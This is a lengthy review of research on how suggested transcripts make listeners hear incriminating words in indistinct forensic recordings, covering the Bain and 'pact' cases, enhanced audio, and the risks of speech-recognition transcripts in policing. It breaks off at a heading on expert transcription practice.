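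The guilty verdicts are even harder to apply to real trials. Each group in Neil's second experiment had only 30 people, who watched one video online and decided alone. Jurors hear other evidence, listen to lawyers dispute the wording and may replay the recording, any of which could expose a mistake in the transcript. But jurors also know far more about the accusation than the volunteers did, which could make an incriminating phrase easier to hear.

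Discussion among jurors could help if one of them hears something different and says so, but it will help less if all 12 have read the same wrong words before hearing the recording.

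## Experiments with recordings from criminal cases

People mishear recordings from real cases in the same way as scripted ones. In experiments with an emergency call and a recording from a bugged house, almost nobody heard the incriminating words in a police transcript before someone suggested them. After the suggestion, the share who heard them ranged from about a quarter to more than half.

Helen Fraser designed most of these experiments. Unlike the researchers who scripted their recordings, she cannot be certain what the speakers said, or in some cases whether they said anything. She can measure how much a transcript changes what people hear, but she needs other evidence to show that the transcript is wrong.

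### The emergency call in the Bain case

In 1994 a young New Zealander, David Bain, rang the emergency services and said he had found his parents and siblings dead. A year later, a jury convicted him of murdering them. The call lasts about a minute and is mostly easy to understand. Nobody at the trial noticed anything special about four seconds of heavy breathing in it.

After a series of appeals that went as far as the Privy Council in London, Bain won a retrial, held in 2009. *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming* (Fraser and Kinoshita, 2021) describes how a police officer digitising the call for the retrial thought he heard "I shot the prick" in the breathing. The four seconds became a disputed utterance, a stretch of speech whose words the parties disagree about. The prosecution wanted the jury to hear the call with a transcript containing the phrase.

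Phonetics experts for both sides agreed that the officer had misheard. They disagreed about the right transcription, and Bain may not have said anything. Some also warned that the phrase could prime the jury. After long legal argument, the judges kept the four seconds out of the trial. The jury heard the call with that section removed, the transcript did not mention it, and Bain was acquitted.

The recording then became public, and Fraser and colleagues used it in 2011 to explore what might have happened if jurors had seen the officer's version. They recruited 190 people through an online link and revealed the evidence in stages. The volunteers first heard the call without knowing that it concerned a murder. Partway through, the researchers randomly divided them into two groups and suggested "I shot the prick" to only one. At the end, both groups learned the full story, including that the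 experts had rejected the phrase and that the retrial jury had acquitted the caller.

Virtually nobody heard the phrase before the researchers suggested it. In a summary for linguists, Fraser and colleagues reported that about 30% of the group that received the suggestion then heard it, and that around half of those people (roughly 15% of the group) still heard it at the end, after learning what the experts thought.

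The other group learned of the phrase only when they were told that every expert had rejected it, but that was enough to make 14% of them hear it too. This is a problem for defence lawyers, who can hardly dispute the words in a transcript without repeating them to the jury.

People who heard the phrase were also much more likely to judge the caller guilty. The phrase may have influenced their verdicts, but the experiment can't establish this. Volunteers who said at the start that they didn't trust the caller were also more likely to find him guilty, and their distrust could have made the phrase easier to hear. The researchers suspected that some people had based their verdict on how he spoke, which a jury would hear with or without a transcript.

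### The whispered "pact"

The effect can be much stronger when listeners know what a case is about. The evidence for this comes from an Australian murder investigation, which Giroux identifies as *R v Clark* (2008). A grandson had killed his elderly grandfather, and the police hid a recording device in the family's home. The killer's father admitted hearing his son's confession after the murder and concealing it from the police, which is a serious crime but much less serious than planning a murder.

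A detective transcribed one of the father's indistinct whispers as "at the start we made a pact". The prosecution argued that father and son had planned the murder together, and the jury agreed. The father received 30 years in prison, ten more than his son.

Other evidence pointed indirectly to a joint plan, but according to Fraser, the whispered phrase was the only direct evidence of any pact. The defence did not consult her until 2011, when the father had no appeals left. She concluded that neither the individual sounds nor the rhythm of the whisper supported the detective's version. Her report supported an application to review the conviction, but the application failed.

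In *The power and persistence of contextual priming*, Fraser and Stevenson (2014) used 14 seconds of the recording in two experiments. Participants heard the excerpt first without a transcript, then with the police version and an alternative. In the first experiment, participants knew nothing about the case, and none heard anything like the "pact" phrase until the researchers suggested it. The suggestion had a weak but statistically significant effect.

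Participants in the second experiment first received a story similar to the real case and an explanation of what the recording was supposed to settle. This time a majority accepted the phrase, and many also seemed to rely on it when giving a verdict on the speaker.

Those listeners were reasoning in a circle, since the story helped them hear the phrase and the phrase then seemed to confirm the story. Suppose the other evidence leads a juror to put the odds at 3 to 1 in favor of a joint plan. If the whisper would sound just as much like "we made a pact" without a plan as with one, hearing it should not change those odds. A juror who thinks the words came from the recording will raise the odds, and so count the other evidence twice.

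The detective was in a similar position when he wrote the transcript, because he knew the prosecution's theory of the case. If that knowledge shaped the phrase, the recording gave the prosecution little new evidence.

### An invented bank account

In *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, Fraser (2017) tested whether people would hear a phrase she had made up. She used a full minute of the same recording and recruited volunteers through email lists and personal contacts. Her analysis covers 76 native English speakers with average or better hearing, from teenagers to people in their seventies. Some were linguists or other scientists.

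The listeners first played the recording as often as they liked, with no information except a hint that it might be forensic, and wrote down what they heard in each 15-second section. In the third section, 93% heard the word "money", but they agreed on little else. Their versions included "we have to get money", "money mortgages?" and "money barbeque garden shed".

Fraser then randomly assigned each person one phrase to find. One group searched for "Adelaide bank account", which she had invented because some syllables in the second section vaguely suggested it. The other searched for the detective's phrase, which he had placed in the first section. Afterwards, people could transcribe the recording again.

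| | "Adelaide bank account" | "At the start we made a pact" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the full phrase before the suggestion | 1 of 76 | 0 of 76 |
| "Definitely" heard it in the expected section | 25 of 37 | 6 of 39 |
| "Thought" they heard it there | 12 of 37 | 5 of 39 |
| Wrote it in the optional second transcript | 24 of 30 | 7 of 31 |

Everyone who searched for the phrase that a researcher had invented found it. Only 11 of 39 people (28%) found the detective's phrase, which had helped to convict a man of murder, in the expected place. The figure in the article's discussion is 31%.

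The wording of the task probably raised both figures, because asking people to locate a phrase implies that it is there. Some may have chosen the best match without being sure they heard it. Writing the words down was a stricter test, and somewhat fewer people did so correctly, though 80% of those who tried again still wrote "Adelaide bank account" in full.

It is less clear that they were wrong. A quarter of the volunteers had written "bank account" before anyone suggested it, and the murder case did involve money, banks and Adelaide. Fraser argues that the phrase leaves out other syllables before, between and after the ones it seems to match. Of the 24 people who wrote it, only one could add any words around it, and those words do not fit the sound. She thinks "barbecue" might have done just as well, and concludes that nobody knows what the speaker said.

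The experiment shows that unanimous agreement among listeners is poor evidence for a transcript once they have all received the same suggestion. It doesn't prove that all 37 people heard words the speaker never said, although the article's title suggests they did.

The suggestion also changed how people heard another part of the recording. Before the suggestion, 3% of listeners wrote "bank" in the first section. Of those who then searched for "Adelaide bank account" and transcribed again, 37% wrote "bank" there, even though the phrase belonged to the second section. Several said they could hear more now that they knew the recording was about a bank account. One wrong phrase in a police transcript could therefore lead readers to mishear passages that the officer left blank.

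The detective had not heard anything about a bank account, although it could have helped the prosecution. He transcribed part of that section as another reference to the pact. Fraser thinks he was listening for evidence of a joint plan, which would explain why he missed a phrase that other people found easily.

### Confidence in the wrong words

Lawyers and judges often decide whether a transcript is fair by listening for themselves, so it matters whether listeners who feel sure are more likely to be right. Fraser and Kinoshita tested this with 50 students at the Australian National University, most of them from an introductory course in forensic linguistics. They played the students 15 seconds of the Bain call, including the breathing, and gave them a correct transcript of the clear speech on either side.

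The students first said whether they heard any words in the breathing and how confident they were. The researchers then told them that some people heard a particular phrase, asked whether the caller might have said it, and did the same with a second phrase. Half of the students received "I shot the prick" and then "I can't breathe", and the other half received them in reverse. Some of the experts at the retrial had tentatively suggested "I can't breathe", which fits the sound better but may also be wrong.

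None of the 50 listeners heard "I shot the prick" before it was suggested to them. About half of each group then accepted it. Nearly all of those who received this suggestion first and accepted it said they were confident, although many had been confident moments earlier that they heard something else or no words at all. All but one of them changed their minds again after the next suggestion.

The number of students who heard no words also fell, from 19 of the 50 at the start to seven after one suggestion and six after both. If jurors are given a transcript of a recording that contains only breathing, most of them may therefore come to believe that somebody is speaking.

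This is good evidence that confidence does not guarantee accuracy. It does not show how closely the two are related in general, because that would require recordings with known words, some of which people heard correctly. The question was also only whether the caller *might* have said something, so a student could answer yes with complete confidence while thinking that he probably did not say it.

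Courts sometimes give jurors two competing transcripts and let them choose. Fraser and Kinoshita argue that this may not protect a defendant, because the wrong version can distract people from the better one. In the group that saw "I shot the prick" first, the share hearing "I can't breathe" fell from 36% to 16%. When the researchers then suggested "I can't breathe" to this group, 68% accepted it, compared with 84% of the group that received it first.

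The difference between 68% and 84% is only four people (17 against 21). The stronger evidence is that about half of the students who had already accepted "I can't breathe" still went on to accept the officer's phrase.

The study's title says that "even judges" can be misled, but no judges took part. The researchers reason that judges hear speech the same way as everyone else, and Fraser has seen lawyers and judges change their minds during a 90-second demonstration with the same recording. But those observations are informal, and nobody has reported how many changed their minds.

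### "Enhanced" recordings

Police and lawyers often have an indistinct recording "enhanced", which means processing it to reduce noise or bring out the speech. In one Australian trial, the judge admitted two enhanced versions of a covert recording after listening to them at a voir dire, a hearing held without the jury to decide whether to admit evidence. He thought he could hear words from the prosecution's transcript more clearly in them than in the original.

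Fraser (2019), in *Enhancing and priming at a voir dire*, played the two processed versions of the recording to listeners and found that they seemed clearer only to people who had already been given the suggested words. The processing had also introduced artefacts, sounds that were not in the original, which made people hear each version differently from the original and from the other. The judge had accepted the prosecution's assurance that the processing simply made the recording clearer.

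Enhancing a recording can also make a bad transcript more believable. Fraser had found this earlier with a recording from a murder investigation, in which the makers of a true-crime documentary claimed that enhancement revealed four incriminating phrases. Her article *'Enhancing' forensic audio* reports that processing can make a recording sound clearer without making it reliably easier to understand. Hardly any of her listeners heard words in either version of the recording, and no two heard the same ones. Once she suggested the filmmakers' phrases, people who heard the enhanced version were more likely to accept them.

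The sounds may not be speech. The Conversation's *Don't believe your ears* mentions evidence, untested in court, that they came from typing. According to the article, someone may have altered them while copying the recording to a cassette, making the typing sound more like a voice.

Clements took this further in *Forensic audio in context*, a 2020 honours thesis at the University of Melbourne. He analysed the enhanced recording and found no identifiable speech sounds. He then played it to 182 volunteers. Only ten formed any opinion about the words before he made a suggestion. He gives this as 6.6%, which implies that the figure covers about 150 people rather than all 182. Those who wrote words down all wrote different ones.

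Clements suggested the filmmakers' phrases to half of the volunteers and four phrases of his own to the rest. Of those given the filmmakers' phrases, 70% heard "Help me Jesus", 67% heard "We're not speaking to you" and 58% heard "What did you find?" His own phrases had less effect. He thinks this was because he matched them to individual sounds in the filmmakers' versions and paid too little attention to rhythm and melody. The rhythm of its syllables may also explain much of the success of "Adelaide bank account".

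He then told half of each group that they were about to hear an enhanced version, but played them the same recording again. More of them accepted the suggested phrases than before. He asked the other half only to listen again, and their acceptance rose even more, so the promise of better sound cannot explain the increase.

This result is troubling for the Australian practice of treating an officer as an ad hoc expert after many hours of listening, because repeated listening may strengthen a mistake as well as correct one. Repetition is also another possible explanation for the judge's impression at the voir dire, since anyone who plays an original and then two enhanced versions has heard the recording three times.

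Clements's volunteers with training in linguistics were just as likely as the others to accept the false phrases and, on average, were more confident when they did. He does not say in his blog post how much training these volunteers had, so the finding may not apply to experienced forensic phoneticians.

In the last stage, Clements asked whether each phrase came from a man, a woman or a child. The question was deliberately leading, since there were no speakers. People who had received the filmmakers' phrases were more likely to choose one of the three. A listener who accepts false words may therefore also attribute them to an imaginary speaker.

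### Results from other research groups

Most of the independent evidence comes from Lange and colleagues in the United States and Giroux in Canada, who used scripted speech in their experiments. Their results support Fraser's general conclusion, but these researchers did not repeat her tests on the same recordings.

In *Expectancy bias and forensic speech research*, Schreuder (2011) played 87 people a Dutch sentence, partly masked by music, in which a speaker said "and then I brought her". Some people first heard an introduction by a television crime reporter. The Dutch word for "brought", *gebracht*, sounds a little like *verkracht* ("raped") and *gepakt* ("grabbed").

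Schreuder reported that 45% of people who heard the introduction wrote a crime-related word, compared with 10% of people who did not hear it. These figures exclude 20 people who wrote some other wrong word, 14 of whom had not heard the introduction. Including them lowers the figures to 39% and 7%, so the exclusions do not explain the difference.

In *Cognitive Biases in Interpreting and Evaluating Degraded Audio Recordings*, Giroux, Connolly and colleagues (2018) gave listeners clear words before similar-sounding degraded ones. The listeners misheard the degraded words as the clear ones, and overestimated how well other people would identify the degraded words.

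One independent result conflicts with the idea that a misheard phrase makes people think a speaker is guilty. In her last experiment, Giroux asked 409 students to rate how likely each speaker was to be guilty, on a scale from 1 to 10. Students who had seen incriminating transcripts misheard 33% of the statements as incriminating, while those who had seen none misheard 26%. But the two groups' average guilt ratings, 5.12 and 5.32, did not differ significantly.

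Giroux's null result is a reason not to assume that every mishearing leads to a harsher verdict, but it does not refute Fraser's findings on verdicts. Giroux's students judged 48 unrelated statements and knew nothing about the alleged crimes, so they could not tell what an incriminating phrase would prove. In the "pact" case, what the father was guilty of could depend on the meaning of one phrase.

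The effect also faded in Giroux's experiment. Some students saw the wrong transcripts and then waited a week before transcribing the recordings without them. Those who had received no jury instructions made incriminating errors 26% of the time, the same rate as students who had never seen a transcript. The instructions may have made no difference after a week because little of the transcripts' effect remained to correct.

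A juror's memory of a transcript might last longer, because a trial is about one case and the lawyers will probably repeat the important phrase. Fraser did not test her volunteers after a delay, so her experiments do not show whether their mishearing would have lasted until a jury deliberated.

### How many listeners resisted

Many people did not hear the suggested words, and the proportion varied greatly from phrase to phrase. The table lists the suggestions for which the researchers reported a percentage or an approximate share.

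| Study | Suggested words | Accepted them | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser and colleagues, emergency call | "I shot the prick" | About 30% | About 70% |
| Fraser and Kinoshita, emergency call | "I shot the prick" | About half | About half |
| Fraser, bugged house | "At the start we made a pact" | 28% | 72% |
| Fraser, bugged house | "Adelaide bank account" | 100% | 0% |
| Clements, documentary | "Help me Jesus" | 70% | 30% |
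| Clements, documentary | "We're not speaking to you" | 67% | 33% |
| Clements, documentary | "What did you find?" | 58% | 42% |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because people are more likely to agree that a caller "might have said" something than to write it down when asked what they hear. This difference in wording may be one reason acceptance of the same phrase in the Bain call rose from about 30% in 2011 to about half in 2021.

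Fraser argues that researchers cannot make people hear just any phrase. People seem to accept a phrase only if it somewhat resembles the sound or a story supports it. The "pact" phrase sounded little like the whisper, so most people who didn't know the story rejected it.

A juror who is certain that a transcript is wrong may still be unable to say what the words are. Fraser and Kinoshita note that in the 2011 experiment, even people who rejected the officer's phrase were distracted by it from the more plausible "I can't breathe".

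If jurors resisted at these rates, they would often begin their deliberations divided. On average, three or four members of a jury of 12 would hear a phrase that 28% of people accept, and six would hear one that half accept. Jurors who did not hear the phrase might persuade the others to doubt the transcript. But they might also agree to play the recording again while someone told them what to listen for, and Clements's results suggest that this would persuade some of them. None of these experiments included a group discussion, so they cannot show which would happen more often.

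### How far the evidence goes

The experiments use very few recordings. Most involve the Bain call, the bugged house or the documentary, and researchers studied these because they already suspected a serious mistake. The results show that a bad transcript can mislead people, but they cannot show how many police transcripts are bad or how much a typical error would matter.

Fraser wrote or co-wrote all of these studies with case recordings except Clements's, which built directly on her work. She had given the defence a report on the "pact" recording before she ran experiments with it, and she has long campaigned for courts to stop relying on police transcripts. This doesn't make her results wrong, and the experiments with scripted speech support them. But the evidence would be stronger if a group with no part in the cases or the campaign repeated the main experiments.

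The evidence that the transcripts were wrong is stronger for some recordings than for others. In the Bain case, experts for both the prosecution and the defence rejected the officer's phrase. For the "pact" recording, the main evidence is Fraser's own analysis. Nobody heard the phrase without prompting, but that is weak evidence by itself, because listeners may also need a transcript to make out words that really are in an indistinct recording.

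For the same reason, the experiments don't measure the benefits of a good transcript. To do that, researchers would need real recordings that are hard to make out but whose words they could confirm, perhaps from a speaker's own microphone or from video. They could then give some listeners an accurate transcript and others a plausible but wrong one, and compare how much each helped or harmed. The current results support checking transcripts more carefully, but they do not show that jurors would do better without one.

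The volunteers differed from jurors in ways that could raise or lower the figures. They knew they were in an experiment on perception, could replay a short clip as often as they liked, and had first heard it without a transcript. Fraser and Kinoshita argue that this should have made them more sceptical than people in court. But they also had nothing to lose by agreeing with a suggestion, heard no lawyer argue against it, and in most experiments spent little time on the task.

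People wrote all the misleading phrases in these experiments, and each was a few words long. None of the researchers gave listeners a full transcript produced by speech recognition software.

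## Whether machine transcripts make the problem worse

People who check a machine transcript leave many of its errors in place, even when the recording is good and finding errors is their only task. Software has one advantage over the police officers who write many transcripts, because it has no information about whom they suspect. No published experiment seems to have compared machine and police transcripts of an indistinct recording, so the evidence about which kind misleads listeners more comes from studies of related problems.

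### What checkers miss

The most direct evidence is an experiment from the University of York, which Harrington described to the House of Lords inquiry in 2025. Participants received a machine transcript and had to find and correct the errors. One speaker had said "But yeah, no", but the software wrote "Yeah I know", which turned a denial into an acknowledgement. Only 40% of participants corrected this error.

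Harrington and James Tompkinson presented a pilot study of the same task at a conference in Leuven, Belgium, in July 2026. Harrington and colleagues report that fewer than half of the participants corrected wrong place names and pronouns, although the audio conditions were favourable.

These may be two accounts of one experiment, but neither confirms this. There could have been more than one, because FSS@York (2026), the news page of the university's forensic speech science group, mentions "several follow-up studies" to Harrington's doctoral research by October 2025.

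Neither account gives the number of participants, which makes the 40% hard to interpret. If 10 people took part, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. With 200 people, the range would be about 33% to 47%.

It is also unclear why people missed the errors. The transcript may have changed what they heard, they may have read it without listening closely, or they might have misheard the speaker even without it. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking another group to transcribe the same recording without seeing the transcript, but neither account mentions such a group.

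The participants knew they were looking for errors. A police officer with a heavy caseload may look less carefully, although an experienced typist might do better than a volunteer.

A second checker should help, but perhaps not much. If two people each had an independent 40% chance of correcting an error, at least one would correct it 64% of the time. But both would read the same wrong words, and an error that sounds right to one is likely to sound right to the other.

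Phonetic training does not remove the problem either. When Harrington and colleagues corrected CrisperWhisper's transcripts of speech by 13 young men, they missed several errors in the first rounds and needed several drafts of each transcript. They concluded that their extensive training had not necessarily protected them from priming.

### Errors that look right and sound right

The same study helps explain why checking is so difficult. The researchers judged that 26.5% of the substitutions changed the meaning but still made sense in context and sounded like the real words. For example, one man said "It's just where you live", and the software wrote "It's just the way you live".

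Substitutions made up 59% of the 1,341 errors, so the number of these plausible errors is roughly:

1,341 × 0.59 ≈ 791 substitutions

791 × 0.265 ≈ 210 plausible errors

210 ÷ 13 ≈ 16 in each five-minute recording

That is about one every 19 seconds, in good audio with only one person speaking. The average is a little misleading, because one man who mumbled accounted for almost 400 of the errors. If his mix of errors was the same as everyone else's, the other 12 men averaged about 12 plausible errors each.

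Many of these errors would not matter to a court. The researchers counted any loss of the original meaning, however small, such as "I didn't know that" becoming "I don't know that". But they did not judge omissions and additions this way, although these can also be hard to spot, as when the software turned "York" into "New York".

The figure also depends on how strictly researchers define a change of meaning. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, in *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, an earlier conference abstract about the same 13 men, counted only considerable changes:

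| | Earlier abstract | November 2026 article |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutions that changed the meaning but made sense | 32.4% | about 40% |
| Share of those that sounded like the real words | 63.4% | about 66% |
| Substitutions with all three features | about 20.5% | 26.5% |
| Number in an average five-minute recording | 12 or 13 | 16 |

The share that sounded right was nearly the same in both analyses, so most of the difference comes from judgments about meaning. Under either definition of a plausible error, a checker would face a dozen or more in five minutes of clear speech.

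Nonsensical errors are easier to find. A reader who sees "good monkey" in a conversation about Sikh culture will probably play the recording again and may recognise "Gurmukhi", the script used to write Punjabi. If the recording is indistinct, however, the reader may notice the error but be unable to work out the right words.

Obvious errors can also harm the speaker. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) had 207 people in the United States watch videos of speakers with various accents giving a talk. Error-filled subtitles lowered the viewers' ratings of the speakers and what they said. The effect was similar for every accent group, but speakers whose accents the software handles badly would have more errors.

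Rating a talk is very different from judging a suspect. Still, the result suggests that jurors might think less of a defendant whose words look confused in a transcript, even if they can hear the defendant speaking.

### Why a good draft can be hard to correct

*Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), a paper on live captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, reviews earlier studies in which people corrected machine-generated text. Their corrections removed only 30% to 50% of the errors. Captioners have to keep up with a live speaker, so a police officer who can pause the recording should be able to do better.

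People in those studies tended to correct the errors that most affected comprehension. That makes sense for captions, but a false phrase that reads well does not make a transcript hard to understand. Checkers with this habit would fix the garbled passages first and leave the errors most likely to mislead a court.

The review also found that correcting a draft is quicker than transcribing from scratch only when the software gets fewer than 30% of the words wrong. The systems that researchers tested on police radio in 2026 all had higher error rates, even after retraining. For recordings as difficult as those, an officer may save no time by correcting the software's draft.

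Correcting machine transcripts can work well in better conditions. *A Recorded Debating Dataset* (2017) reports that, in the researchers' experience, having people correct machine transcripts of debate speeches could halve the time needed while keeping the quality about the same. The transcribers had passed a test requiring at least 98% accuracy.

This is a good argument for using software on clear recordings, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of plausible errors. The York recordings produced only about 1.6 such errors per 100 words. A transcriber could leave them all in and still meet a 98% accuracy standard, provided the rest of the transcript was almost perfect.

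Good software may also make people check less carefully. Harrington and colleagues cite a warning from research on medical note-taking software that reviews may become more cursory once users think the output is "good enough". A checker who has read 20 correct lines has some reason to trust the next one, but the software's confidence in that line may have been much lower.

Organisations may not notice this if they measure only speed. The British Ministry of Justice uses a program called Justice Transcribe to transcribe and summarise probation meetings. According to Harrington and colleagues, the ministry regularly publishes the number of meetings summarised and an estimate of the time saved, but no measure of accuracy. Staff who check only the summary may never see the transcription error behind a false statement.

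### Software that does not know the case

The best argument for machine transcripts is that software can transcribe a recording without being given the police theory of the case. In the "pact" experiments, people were much less likely to hear the detective's phrase if they did not know the story of the case. Software that receives only the audio should therefore be less likely to make that particular mistake.

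Software can produce incriminating words by accident, even though it does not suspect anyone. Harrington's evidence describes a test in which one system transcribed "dragon curry" as "drug coverage" from a phone recording of a conversation in a noisy pub. The system probably produced this phrase because the words partly matched the sound and were common in its training material.

An officer's mistakes when transcribing may repeatedly favour the prosecution, whereas software should make some errors that help a suspect and some that harm one. Software with no bias towards guilt could still be unfair to particular groups, because it makes more errors with some accents and voices than with others.

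Investigators can also turn random errors into biased evidence by choosing which recordings to follow up. Suppose the software wrongly adds a reference to drugs in five recordings and wrongly removes a denial from another five. An officer who searches for "drug" will find the first five recordings, but no search will find a denial that is missing from the transcript. The software's errors were balanced, but those that reach the case file mostly point towards guilt.

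The software's lack of information about the case can also cause errors. Fraser accepts that investigators can often make out more of a recording than other people can. She attributes this to their knowledge of the case, whereas the law assumes it comes from repeated listening. An officer may correctly recognise a suspect's nickname or the name of a local street that the software replaces with a more common word. Giving the software a list of names and expected words from the investigation might correct some of these errors, but it would also reintroduce some of the bias.

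The software produces its draft without information about the case, but in practice an officer then checks it, listening to the recording with both the police theory and the software's suggested words in mind. The officer may accept the software's mistakes and add new ones, or change an innocent phrase that was correct.

Police could keep more of the benefit by transcribing the recording before seeing the software's version, then comparing the two. If an officer heard an incriminating phrase and the software produced something different, police would have reason to ask for an independent opinion. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the phrase was right, because the same misleading sound could have caused the same error in both transcripts.

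### Speed and the appearance of neutrality

Software can transcribe recordings that nobody would otherwise have had time to work through. A person typically takes four to ten hours to transcribe an hour of speech, while current software can do it in well under a minute. This could help the defence as well as the police, since an overlooked recording may contain an alibi.

If police used machines to transcribe many more recordings, the transcripts could mislead more people in total even if each one were better than an officer's. A force that transcribed ten times as many recordings would need a tenth as many misleading errors per transcript to keep the total the same. A weakness in a widely used program can also affect cases across the country, rather than just those one officer works on.

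People may also trust software because it has no stake in the result. In the Public Services Committee's *Police transcription* (2025), Fraser says that lawyers inevitably respond to her explanation of the problems with indistinct recordings by asking why she does not use AI, since it is "so much more objective". Having no stake makes software objective in a limited sense, but it does not make the transcript accurate. Defence lawyers know to ask whether an officer wanted to hear a confession, but they may not think to question a program's transcript as closely.

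It is not clear whether jurors trust software as much as the lawyers do. Some may trust a machine transcript more than an officer's, while others may trust it less because they have seen inaccurate automatic video captions.

### Doubt and cross-examination

A human transcriber who cannot make out a phrase can write "unclear", although police transcripts do not always do this. CrisperWhisper marked none of the unintelligible passages in the York recordings.

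Software may also hide a speaker's uncertainty or confusion. *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (2025) tested WhisperX, a program based on Whisper, on recorded slips of the tongue. When speakers mixed up sounds within a word, the software wrote the word they intended 81% of the time and reproduced the slip only 2% of the time. When they said the wrong word altogether, it wrote the intended word 43% of the time and the spoken one 31% of the time. The remaining transcriptions were wrong in other ways.

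These corrections are helpful for most purposes, but in a criminal case it may matter that a suspect said one name and then changed it to another, because lawyers could argue about whether this was a slip or a lie. People also tidy up speech when they transcribe it, but a court can ask them whether they did.

Tompkinson told the committee that a human transcriber can explain to a police officer or a jury how they produced a transcript, but it is unclear who would answer for one written by AI. The officer who checked it could describe the checking, but not explain why the software produced a particular word.

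Cross-examination has limits with human transcribers as well. A lawyer can ask a detective what he knew about the case, how often he listened and whether he considered other words. But Fraser and Kinoshita found that primed listeners are often confident, so the detective may honestly say he is sure of the phrase.

Software cannot answer questions, but it can be tested in ways that would not work with a detective, who can't forget the case and listen afresh. Experts can run the same file again, remove the conversation before a disputed phrase, or use similar recordings whose words are known. But these tests require the original audio file, the settings and the exact version of the software. If the police used an online service that has since changed, the defence may be unable to reproduce the transcript.

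### Are hallucinations as persuasive as near misses?

If listeners can hear the speech clearly enough to notice a mismatch, they should find hallucinations easier to reject than near misses, because hallucinations do not resemble the recorded sound.

The experiments by Sohoglu and colleagues are good evidence that near misses can change what people hear. Beck, Kardatzki and Ethofer (2014), in *Mondegreens and Soramimi as a Method to Induce Misperceptions of Speech Content*, produced a similar effect with songs by showing listeners alternative lyrics that sounded like the real ones. Familiarity with the song made no difference. An officer who has played a recording many times may therefore still be misled by a near miss in the transcript.

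The effect of mismatched text depends on the quality of the recording. In Sohoglu and colleagues' first experiment, seeing a word different from the spoken one made easily understood speech seem less clear, but had no measurable effect when the speech was impossible to understand without help. The researchers note that listeners already rated this speech very low, so the ratings may have had little room to fall.

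Brain recordings also suggest that clear sound helps people notice when speech differs from what they have read. Sohoglu and Davis (2020), in *Rapid computations of spectrotemporal prediction error support perception of degraded speech*, measured people's brain activity as they read a word and then heard a degraded one. When the two did not match, better sound quality strengthened the brain's representation of the spoken word. Someone who plays a clear recording should therefore have a good chance of noticing an invented sentence in the transcript.

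A poor recording has less sound that could contradict the transcript, but listeners may still get some information from it. Sohoglu and colleagues cite earlier research in which written words affected how people heard noise that rose and fell like speech, but not how they heard steady white noise.

A hallucination may therefore be more persuasive over some noises than others. Steady hiss from an empty car contains little that sounds like speech, so a juror who reads "thank you" in the transcript may hear nothing to support it. Breathing, typing and muffled conversation have rhythms that could fit a phrase. This may be why many listeners accepted the phrases suggested for the breathing in the Bain call and for the documentary recording that may contain only typing.

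A transcript suggests particular words, which may influence listeners much more than a hint that somebody is speaking. Such a hint may not be enough to make people hear voices. *Paranormal experiences, sensory-processing sensitivity, and the priming of pareidolia* (2022) found that suggesting to listeners that recordings were paranormal did not increase the number of voices they reported, although an earlier, smaller experiment had found that a similar suggestion did.

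The experiments on breathing and typing may be a poor guide to hallucinations because people chose the false phrases used in them. The officer in the Bain case wrote down "I shot the prick" because it sounded right to him, so the phrase had already persuaded at least one listener. No listener has vetted a hallucination in this way, and it may have the wrong length or rhythm for the noise. Fraser chose "Adelaide bank account" because some of its syllables vaguely fit the recording, so her experiment does not show that people would accept just any invented phrase.

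Near misses are therefore probably more dangerous than hallucinations when listeners can make out some of the speech. The difference should shrink as the recording gets worse, and a hallucination that fits the rhythm and subject of the conversation might be just as persuasive as a near miss. This is an inference from experiments with single words, songs and phrases written by people. None of the experiments tested machine transcripts of indistinct recordings.

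Priming also matters only if someone listens to the recording. An investigator who reads hallucinated text and never plays the recording can believe it no matter how poorly it matches the audio.

### The missing experiment

Harrington and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that researchers needed to test further whether machine transcripts significantly prime listeners. Specialists do not seem to have done this testing. The July 2026 conference programme of the International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics (IAFPA, 2026) listed 21 talks and 29 posters, but no title mentioned priming by machine transcripts. The closest was a poster by Harrington on how untrained listeners' transcription errors change as noise increases.

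Researchers could test this directly by recording conversations with a close microphone for each speaker, to establish what people said, and another microphone hidden in the room or car. Participants would hear only the hidden microphone's recordings, which should range from fairly clear to almost unintelligible and include stretches where nobody speaks.

Everyone would first write down what they heard without any help. The researchers would then randomly divide them into five groups:

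| Transcript provided | What the group would show |
|---|---|
| None | Whether people hear more just by listening again |
| Accurate | How much a good transcript helps |
| Written by an officer who knows the police theory | The effect of an officer's errors |
| Written by software | The effect of the software's errors |
| Written by software and corrected by that kind of officer | Which errors checking removes or adds |

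The officers would need to work from a realistic account of an alleged crime. Without one, the test would remove the bias that software is supposed to avoid. Researchers could also tell some participants that software wrote the officer's transcript, and tell others that an officer wrote the software's. This would show whether people's trust in a transcript depends on who or what they think produced it.

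The researchers could compare near misses with hallucinations by inserting both kinds of error into otherwise accurate transcripts. The false phrases should be equally long and equally incriminating, and they should appear at the same point in the recording, with some listeners shown the near miss and others the hallucination. Otherwise, a hallucinated confession might seem more persuasive than a near miss just because it was more dramatic.

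The main results would be how many false words participants accepted and how many real words they recovered. Researchers should also count correct words that participants changed to wrong ones, and ask some participants for a verdict after a delay.

The experiment would not have to be enormous. Suppose 40% of one group and 60% of another accept a particular false phrase. The number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

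n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

If the acceptance rates were 40% and 50%, each group would need about 384 people. Testing several phrases and recordings would give more information from each participant and make the result less likely to depend on one unusual phrase.

Researchers may soon be able to do some of this work with the police. According to FSS@York, the Public Services Committee recommended in December 2025 that a few forces hold official trials of AI transcription. Trials that measured only speed and word error rate would not answer the main question. The software could make more errors overall than police officers do and still be less dangerous to defendants, if its transcripts led fewer listeners to hear incriminating words that nobody had said.

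## How experts transcribe unclear speech and which standards apply

An expert can spend 60 to 100 minutes transcribing one minute of unclear speech. Richard Rhodes of the Forensic Voice Centre provided this estimate for Harrington's evidence to the House of Lords. At that rate, an hour of audio from a bugged car would take between 8 and 13 working days, not including the time to write a report. The work is slow because experts transcribe the same speech several times, usually starting without any information about the case.

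### From the first draft to the report

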